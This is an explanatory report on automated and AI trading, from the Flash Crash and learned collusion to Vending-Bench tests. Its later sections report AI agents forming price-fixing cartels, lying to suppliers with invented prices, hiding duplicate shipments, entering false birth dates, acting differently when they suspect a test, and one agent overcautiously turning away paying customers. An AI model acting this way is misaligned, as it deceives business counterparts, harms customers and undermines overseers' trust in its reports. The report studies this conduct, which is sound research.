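Rule-based systems include high-frequency traders, which hold shares for seconds or less and, by outside estimates, commonly account for around half of US share trading. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites a 2020 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, which found that both ordinary and professional investors use algorithms to analyse the market and place orders.

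Learning systems are harder to count because firms keep their methods secret and a single program may combine fixed rules with learned forecasts. Royal Bank of Canada has offered clients a learning system called Aiden since 2020. It learns by trial and error how to split a large order into small ones, which is a much narrower job than choosing what to buy.

Professional trading desks have so far given language-model agents little freedom. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, the traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing that agents are a long way off, but they have a point about relationships,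 since people still arrange many large bond and share deals by phone or chat.

Cryptocurrency traders have been less cautious. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year language-model agents were routinely trading with real money in public markets. Both accounts can be true, because hobbyists trading cryptocurrency don't need approval from a risk department.

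Different kinds of trading software can also behave differently in the same situation. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning and language-model investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Heavy withdrawals can force a fund to sell assets at low prices, which hurts the investors who stay. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. The language models followed the logic of the game but differed in their beliefs about it, which made the outcome harder to predict. A regulator who tested only one kind of investor could therefore misjudge how the other would behave.

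### The speed race

When news changes what a share is worth, the orders already in the order book are briefly out of date. For example, a market maker may be offering shares at $10.01 when a jump in a related market makes them worth $10.03. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while other fast traders try to buy the shares first. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so a lead of a millionth of a second can decide whether the offer is cancelled or filled.

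Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), they counted an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

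A typical race is worth only about £2 to the winner, but market makers recover their losses by charging everyone a slightly wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this costs traders about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. They also estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets.

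Much of the money that trading firms spend on speed has no benefit for society, because if every firm buys a connection one microsecond faster, the same firms win the same races. Language-model agents don't take part in these races, since an agent that needs one second to reply is about 100,000 times too slow.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. E-minis are futures that rise and fall in value with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

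The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, or 3,600 if volume rose to 40,000.

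At first, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, and together they held about 3,300. They normally keep their holdings small, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. Few other buyers were left, and the traders began rapidly buying from and selling to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

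The program's designers had in effect used volume to measure how much selling the market could absorb, but much of the volume that afternoon was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. By 2:45, bids for E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

| Program | Rule | Why it looked sensible | Effect that afternoon |
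|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's selling program | Sell 9% of recent volume | Keeps the seller a small part of the market | Sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | Keep holdings small | Limits losses | Sold contracts they had just bought |
| Arbitrage programs | Buy futures when they are cheaper than the shares, and sell the shares | Keeps the two prices in line | Spread the fall to shares |
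| Share market makers | Pause after extreme price moves | Guards against faulty data | Removed bids when sellers needed them |

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Share trading was still disrupted because many market makers had withdrawn or were quoting much worse prices. Some sell orders reached one-cent bids that market makers had posted only to meet a rule requiring them to always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities that had gone through at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Most prices were back near normal by 3 p.m.

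The official account has critics. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing E-minis before and on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers still dispute how much he contributed. His orders don't explain why the fund's program kept selling faster as other traders left the market.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes the crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting together. The official report only partly supports this description. High-frequency traders did behave alike, but the selling program, the arbitrage programs and the share market makers followed quite different rules, and the damage came from how those rules interacted. Ensuring that programs differed would not have been enough to prevent the damage.

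A test of the selling program against the previous week's prices would probably have found nothing wrong either, because recorded prices and volumes don't change when a test program sells. The fund had once sold a similar amount over more than five hours, using several programs and human judgment.

### Speculators that learn restraint

Investors might never notice if a few well-informed trading programs learned to compete less hard, whereas everyone could see the Flash Crash, which was over within an hour.

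Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is really worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they buy *x* and *y* thousand shares, the first one's profit in thousands of dollars is

x(12 − x − y).

In equilibrium, each speculator buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches $108, and each makes $16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise only to $106 and each would make $18,000. But a speculator whose rival buys 3,000 can make $20,250 by buying 4,500, which leaves the rival with $13,500. Speculators are therefore tempted to place large orders, just as sellers in the kettle example are tempted to undercut each other.

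Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, worked out in theory when such restraint is possible. They then simulated a market in which the speculators were programs that learn by trial and error. These programs kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intention to collude.

In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes two ways this happens, which he calls "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". In the first, the programs learn to use the price as a trigger, which works when others do little random trading. If the price rises to $107.50 instead of $106, somebody has probably bought too much, so the programs go back to trading aggressively for a while. This threat makes it worthwhile for each program to hold back.

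With a lot of random trading, the price can't serve as a trigger, because an unrelated buyer could easily have caused the rise. The programs still end up restrained because bad luck affects their learning more lastingly than good luck. A large order sometimes loses money by chance, and a program that learns from the loss may stop placing large orders, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. An unusually good result does less lasting harm, because the program tries the same thing again and the new results correct its overestimate. Programs with this flaw drop aggressive strategies too readily, and if all of them have it, all of them profit.

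Other investors lose in both cases. Someone who sells the share at $106 when competition would have raised it to $108 gets $2 less. The price also contains less information, since it has moved only half of the way to the share's true value instead of two thirds. Goldstein also reports lower liquidity.

These results come from what Dou and colleagues call a theoretical laboratory, where speculators face few rivals. In a real market, a third firm that discovered the same information could buy the shares the other two left unbought. A regulator would also have trouble telling learned restraint from ordinary caution, because traders already split their orders to avoid moving the price.

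### Planners and trend followers

The same researchers have since studied programs that plan several steps ahead. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a few informed speculators trade alongside investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs in this market would normally bet against a mispriced share, but they can't raise enough money to correct the price.

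The planners learn to create a bubble. Suppose a share's true value is $100 and, as before, its price moves $1 for every 1,000 shares bought or sold. Two planners together buy 4,000 shares at an average of $102, raising the price to $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy 6,000 more at an average of $107, raising the price to $110. The planners then sell their shares at an average of $108, making $24,000 and lowering the price to $106. When the trend followers sell too, the price falls back to $100, and they lose $24,000.

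Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presents a way for informed AI speculators to manipulate trend-following investors. According to Goldstein, the programs learn to coordinate their purchases and later sales, which produces a crash-like reversal and more volatile prices. Each program would like to sell before the other, since the first to sell gets the best prices, but if both rushed, the bubble would burst earlier and they would earn less.

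A 1990 paper by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that rational traders could profit by buying early to attract trend followers, so human speculators don't need AI to do this. Newer work adds that programs may find the strategy themselves, even if their owners only asked for profit. But the theory depends on trend followers continuing to buy when prices rise. If they lost money in every bubble, some would presumably run out of money or change their rules.

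### Many investors, few models

Language models could also cause trouble simply by giving many investors the same advice. Suppose 100 agents each place an order whose random part has a variance of 1, and every pair of orders has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their total is

100 + 100 × 99 × ρ.

Suppose 100 agents each place orders with a variance of 1. If the agents are independent, the variance of their total order is 100, and the total typically swings by the square root of that, about 10. If each pair of agents has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5,050 and the total swings by about 71. An auditor who examines only one agent can't see this correlation. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) uses a related argument to show that agents can all pass individual audits and still make the market fragile together.

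Switching to another company's model may not make a trading agent behave very differently from its competitors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents the most detailed model of what this could do to a market. Each simulated client has an agent that assesses 20 large American shares, checks the client's risk and trades. The share prices start from real returns between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' orders then push them up or down. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%.

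Kohli first asked how many independent opinions the agents really hold. With a very large number of clients, the answer approaches

1 / ((1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)),

where *h* is the share of each agent's view that is specific to its client, ρ is how far different companies' models agree, and *H* is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. One chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026, which makes *H* about 0.66. With *h* at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48, millions of clients amount to about two independent investors. Spreading them over endless equally popular models would raise this only to about 3.5.

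Surprisingly, having one dominant provider did not make crashes worse in the simulation. Kohli measured the five-day fall caused by the agents themselves that is exceeded only 1% of the time. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed this fall by 0.2% of its size, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fall did grow with the agents' share of the market, from 0.62% of the market's value when they controlled 1% to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

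When agents act on their opinions of companies, they mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that prefers Apple to Exxon buys Apple and sells Exxon, so the market as a whole hardly moves. A market-wide fall requires agents to get out of shares altogether, and their automatic risk rules make them do this at about the same time. Agents that checked risk every day and traded immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month.

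Concentration still leads agents to crowd into the same individual shares, and it makes a mistake at one provider more dangerous. When Kohli fed false bad news to the dominant provider's agents for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05%. The same news given to one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents controlling 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, they added 8.58 percentage points to a fall of about 40%. In the slower crash of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final fall was slightly smaller than without them.

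These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. Its agents follow rules instead of running on real language models, and it has no bargain hunters to buy what the agents are selling. Kohli, an independent researcher, notes that data on such trading don't yet exist at scale. The distinction between shared opinions and shared selling rules seems more trustworthy than the percentages, because it follows from how each affects the total amount of selling.

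### Contests between language models

Several groups have let language models trade in live markets. In October 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22% and OpenAI's GPT-5 was down 63%. DeepSeek's model more than doubled its money partway through but finished only about 5% ahead.

A little arithmetic shows how weak this evidence is. If cryptocurrency prices have a volatility of 80% a year, a typical swing over 17 days is

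80% × √(17/365) = 17%.

On average, the luckiest of six traders with no skill would finish about 1.27 such swings ahead, or 22%, the same as the winner's return. The models in the contest could also trade with borrowed money, which makes luck matter more.

To tell skill from luck, one can compare a trader's average extra return with its volatility. Over *T* years the test statistic is

(annual extra return / annual volatility) × √T,

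and researchers usually want a value of about 2. A very good investor who beats the market by 10% a year with a volatility of 20% would need 16 years to reach it. In a faster-moving strategy with twice as much extra return as volatility, one year would do.

Other trials had more agents or ran for longer. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days and found that high scores on ordinary tests did not translate into better trading results. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), some agents did better than buying and holding, but results varied with the underlying model. One agent trading Tesla shares lost 38.72% with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and no model was consistently best across assets. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arena that opened on 19 November 2025, where models traded American shares hourly with $10,000 of simulated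 money each. The models were better at explaining markets than at trading profitably.

The largest record of live trading comes from DX Terminal Pro, a platform where 3,505 agents traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All ran on the same Qwen model, which the platform called 7.5 million times, or about 100 times a day for each agent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* finds no sign that these agents could predict whether prices would rise or fall. Agents on a successor platform, which ran from June to August mostly with simulated money, lost money and did worse than ordinary investors.

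Trading with simulated money also involves no real competition, because an imaginary order takes no shares out of the order book and so no other trader reacts to it. Even a real $10,000 account is too small to affect prices noticeably in a busy market. These contests therefore give some evidence of how well a model forecasts prices, but very little of what would happen if thousands of large accounts used it. The DX Terminal Pro agents are a closer test of that, because they traded only 12 small novelty tokens, whose prices their own orders could plausibly move.

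### Warnings from the Bank of England

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, raised these problems in May 2024, before language-model traders were common. His speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed how firms' use of AI models could harm financial stability. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024) picks out two themes: deep-learning traders are complex and unpredictable, and a trader built only to maximise profit might collude or destabilise the market.

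In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By 12 November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

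In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) focused on herding, where agents respond in the same way to the same events. She said this could make a crisis worse, especially if the agents' goals drift from the ones their owners set. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulations to find out which design choices cause herding. Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether markets need a kill switch for faulty AI models.

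In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms adopted more advanced AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee looked at many agents responding to similar information across different institutions.

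None of these warnings describes a market crisis that AI agents have already caused. Simulations like those by Dou and colleagues and by Kohli make collusion and herding plausible, and the Flash Crash shows how quickly liquidity can disappear. How soon these risks will matter depends mainly on how much money firms let agents trade without approval, and Breeden said that amount could change quickly.

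### Halts, caps and batch auctions

Any new limit on automated trading has to be weighed against the benefits automation has brought investors. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, examines the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic price quotes in 2003. The exchange introduced the system a few shares at a time, which let the researchers compare shares that had it with shares that didn't yet. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares but had no clear effect on small ones. Other changes also helped lower trading costs, including a cut in the smallest price step from 12.5 cents in 1997 to one cent in 2001.

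Circuit breakers are the oldest limit in wide use. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In 2010 the first threshold was 10%, so the Flash Crash never reached it. Regulators later added price bands for individual shares, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band.

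A pause gives people time to check whether a fall has a real cause, and the five seconds in 2010 seem to have been enough for buyers to return. But traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and stopped it for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Pausing individual shares has also caused problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in American shares and funds made it hard to value the funds, because some of their holdings weren't trading.

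In Kohli's simulation, measures that act before a crash worked better than waiting for a 7% fall. Spreading each agent's trades over five days reduced tail losses by 24%, and giving agents different risk thresholds reduced them by 52%. Capping the agents' share of trading once their orders passed 20% of normal volume reduced them by 35%. Using all three measures reduced tail losses by 63% at no measurable cost to clients, and the cap then applied on only 0.7% of days. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also favours caps that apply before a trade, along with a greater variety of models. Kohli's evidence suggests that using different models would protect against one company's mistakes but not against everyone selling at once.

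To curb the speed race, Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges use batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fill them at a single price that balances supply and demand. A lead of 5 microseconds would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, a chance of 1 in 20,000. The traders chasing the market maker's $10.01 offer would also have to outbid each other, which would push the price close to $10.03 and remove most of their gain of two cents a share.

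The 17% saving that Aquilina and colleagues estimate would come on top of the earlier gains from automation, because market makers could still use software to set their prices. The obstacles are mostly practical. If one exchange batches its orders and the others don't, traders who want an immediate deal will go elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent auctions for years and moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Batch auctions would do little about the other problems. Two speculators can hold back in an auction too, and waiting a tenth of a second makes no difference to agents that sell over several days.

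Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch for AI traders. It would stop a faulty agent from selling, but it could also remove buyers. Market makers in shares made the Flash Crash worse by switching themselves off. If AI agents come to supply a large part of a market's bids, regulators would need a way to stop the agents' selling while leaving their bids in place.

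## Testing a model alone and against rivals

Andon Labs, the start-up that helped set up the newsroom snack shop, also made Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the same models run the same vending machine with and without competitors. Researchers can use it to compare a model's results alone with its results against rivals.

### The simulated shop

Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that models had trouble running a vending machine over long periods, even though the individual steps, such as ordering stock and setting prices, are simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and then behaved erratically. The failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

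The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. Some suppliers overcharge, change the terms or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

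A model takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages to complete a year. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. No model has come close to that.

In Vending-Bench Arena, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the models knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms. They could also report a rival to management, which sent an automatic reply but took no action.

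The model already faces opponents in the single-player version, because the suppliers bargain for higher prices. The arena adds rival sellers, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of competition between shops rather than of having any opponent at all.

### The same models with and without competitors

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models alone and against rivals, and reported the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

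| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the arena (four games) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

The fall is the difference between the two balances divided by the balance alone. For GPT-6 Sol, it is

(14,428 − 10,530) / 14,428 = 27%.

These falls are smaller than they would be if the three machines had shared one machine's customers. Each balance would then have dropped by about two thirds, and price wars would have cut it further. The three machines finished with $26,554 between them, nearly twice what GPT-6 Sol made alone. Either the arena has more customers, or a single machine leaves many of them unserved. The percentages therefore reflect both the harm from competition and the benefit of a busier market.

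Opus 5.5 came last alone and second in the arena, but its lead over Grok there was only $164. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, most of the top ten models have margins of error of $1,000 to $2,000. If each average is uncertain by $1,300, the difference between two of them is uncertain by

√(1,300² + 1,300²) ≈ $1,840.

That is more than the $1,302 gap between Grok and Opus 5.5 when each runs alone, so the ranking of these two models is uncertain in both versions.

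GPT-6 Sol won three of the four arena games, which sounds decisive but isn't. Among three equally good players, a particular one wins at least three games out of four with probability

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9,

so one of the three will do so a third of the time. The size of GPT-6 Sol's lead, more than $2,400 in the arena and nearly $3,900 alone, is better evidence that it was the strongest.

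An earlier pair of models also swapped places at the top. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. In the July arena, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished with about $3,200. Opus 5 made 37% less than it did alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 23% less. The leads are again small compared with the margins of error, so this reversal could also be luck.

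Some news reports hid the reversal by mixing up the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give $11,182 as Opus 5's balance against competitors. The Andon Labs leaderboard shows that this was its average balance when it ran alone. Opus 5 broke the most agreements with its rivals, so the wrong figure makes it look as if breaking them won the contest.

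### Cartels, invented quotes and refunds

None of the three models in the September arena colluded, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often recall prices incorrectly.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The detailed examples of lying to suppliers come from runs without competitors, so rivalry between shops can't fully explain the lying.

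Earlier Claude models had colluded too. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water in the arena to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

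The models' conduct improved for a while. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing schemes, but less often, and showed none of the earlier deception. After one such agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also ran its business less well than Opus 4.7, sending about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

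Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published two weeks later, reports a regression. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But a larger share of its emails were about coordination, too.

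Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, and TechRepublic reports that it broke eleven truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, describes an episode in which all three models were paying $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then undercut them by charging $2.14.

As in the kettle example, each model is tempted to undercut its rivals, because arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. But these models had explicitly agreed on prices by email, so they didn't have to learn restraint from prices alone. Breaking a price agreement is bad faith towards a rival, but it gives customers lower prices.

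Cheating doesn't seem to win these games. Fable 5 lost to both of its opponents in June. TechRepublic reports that across the July games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still came first. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game over six games, or 1.5% of its final balance.

These results don't show a steady trend towards better or worse conduct. Andon Labs had cited earlier GPT models as an example of high scores without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. The opponents also changed from round to round, and a model can form a cartel only if another participant agrees. The absence of collusion by Opus 5.5 is still informative, because the model considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time.

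### Whether the models know it is a simulation

A model that lies to suppliers it has identified as simulated may not lie to a real company. The transcripts give this objection some support. Opus 4.8 noted that messages about pricing were allowed "in this sim" before it agreed to raise prices, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

The instructions also push models to win by any means, under terms that few shop managers face. The standard prompt tells a model that only its final balance matters. The arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview went further and threatened to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's part in Anthropic's safety report on that model.

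The clearest case of a model recognising the test came in November 2026. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench research paper that every product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a number for how strongly sales react to price.

That knowledge could be worth a lot. Suppose sales fall by about 3% for each 1% rise in price. Under a simple demand formula with that property, the most profitable price for a drink that costs $1.50 is

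1.50 × 3 / (3 − 1) = $2.25.

A model that knew the number could set this price on the first day instead of experimenting for weeks. But Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Fable suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of the poor result, since the model also bargained weakly and had memory problems.

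In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a co-founder of Petersson's company, Andon Labs, answers the Monopoly comparison by saying that people reliably know when they are playing a game, while it is less clear that models do. Fable 5.2 happened to be right that its customers were invented, but a model with the same suspicions in a real shop might ignore a real complaint.

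A model that knows it is in a simulation may still refuse to cheat. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 as ruling out price-fixing because it was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". But later in the same run, the model considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Some models behave better because they suspect a test. Opus 4.8 turned down one offer to collude because it was "probably against the rules", and it considered what punishment the simulation might contain. That reason for restraint would disappear in a real market where no one was visibly enforcing the rules.

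So the simulation could make a model look worse or better than it would be in business. The transcripts are good evidence that a model can plan a cartel and may go through with it when its only goal is profit, but not of how often this would happen with real customers. Repeating the arena with an explicit ban on price-fixing and false quotes would be useful, since any sensible company would give its agent such a rule.

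### Fifteen real businesses

When a test uses real money, bad conduct can't be excused on the grounds that nobody gets hurt. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest that Andon Labs began on 30 November 2026, in which three models each started five companies with $1,000 apiece. The models chose their own business ideas and had real bank accounts, payment systems, websites and email. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, avoid unsolicited sales messages and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

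All 15 companies lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) lists each company's result, from which the averages can be calculated.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per company | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It spent $65 per company on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers. Andon Labs says the model had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was still correct, because a company that did nothing would have done better than all 15.

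Claude Fable 5.2 found customers but paid too much for them. Its five companies took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711, or $156 per sale. The average sale brought in $63. Every sale came through Google ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on an ad bought something. If the rate had been 4%, which Faisal gives as typical for companies run by people, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, nearly enough to cover the spending.

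The models also differed in honesty. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. These are only a few incidents, but they occurred in dealings with real companies.

Three days is a very short time to judge a new business, and the losses exclude the cost of running the models. The contest also provides little evidence about rivalry between agents. Andon Labs ranked the models against each other, but their companies sold different things and mostly competed with ordinary businesses for customers and advertising space, so one model's success barely affected another's score. In the vending arena, a cheap drink in one machine takes a sale from another.

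### When the ranking depends on the field

Scores from an arena have a problem that solo scores don't. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play each other in pairs. A beats B by 10 points, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. In a field where half the opponents are copies of B and a quarter each are copies of A and C, agent A's average is

0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−10) = +2.5.

The agents haven't changed in the other rows of this table, only the opponents they meet.

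| Field of opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half B, a quarter each A and C | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Half C, a quarter each A and B | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Half A, a quarter each B and C | 0 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the three can come top, so the question of which is best has no answer until someone says who the opponents are.

Cycles like this occur among real programs. In 2022, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. A later version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by getting it to make strange blunders. Yet the attacking programs played Go so badly that an amateur could beat them, even though the same amateur would lose to KataGo.

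The field also matters without a cycle. In the tent example, if a share *q* of the opponents concede, an agent that always holds firm earns more than one that always concedes when

7q > 4q + (1 − q),

which means when more than a quarter of opponents concede. A test with mostly polite counterparts would recommend the stubborn agent, and a test with mostly stubborn ones would recommend the polite agent.

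For the same reason, arena scores from different rounds can't be compared. Opus 5.5 made $8,094 in September and Opus 5 made about $7,000 in July, but they faced different opponents. Single-player scores are easier to compare over time because every model deals with the same simulated suppliers and customers.

### Exploitability

An alternative to averaging over a field is to ask how badly an agent could do against an opponent that has worked out its weaknesses. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses, relative to its equilibrium result, against an opponent that plays the best response to it. In a two-player zero-sum game,

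exploitability = equilibrium payoff − payoff against the best response.

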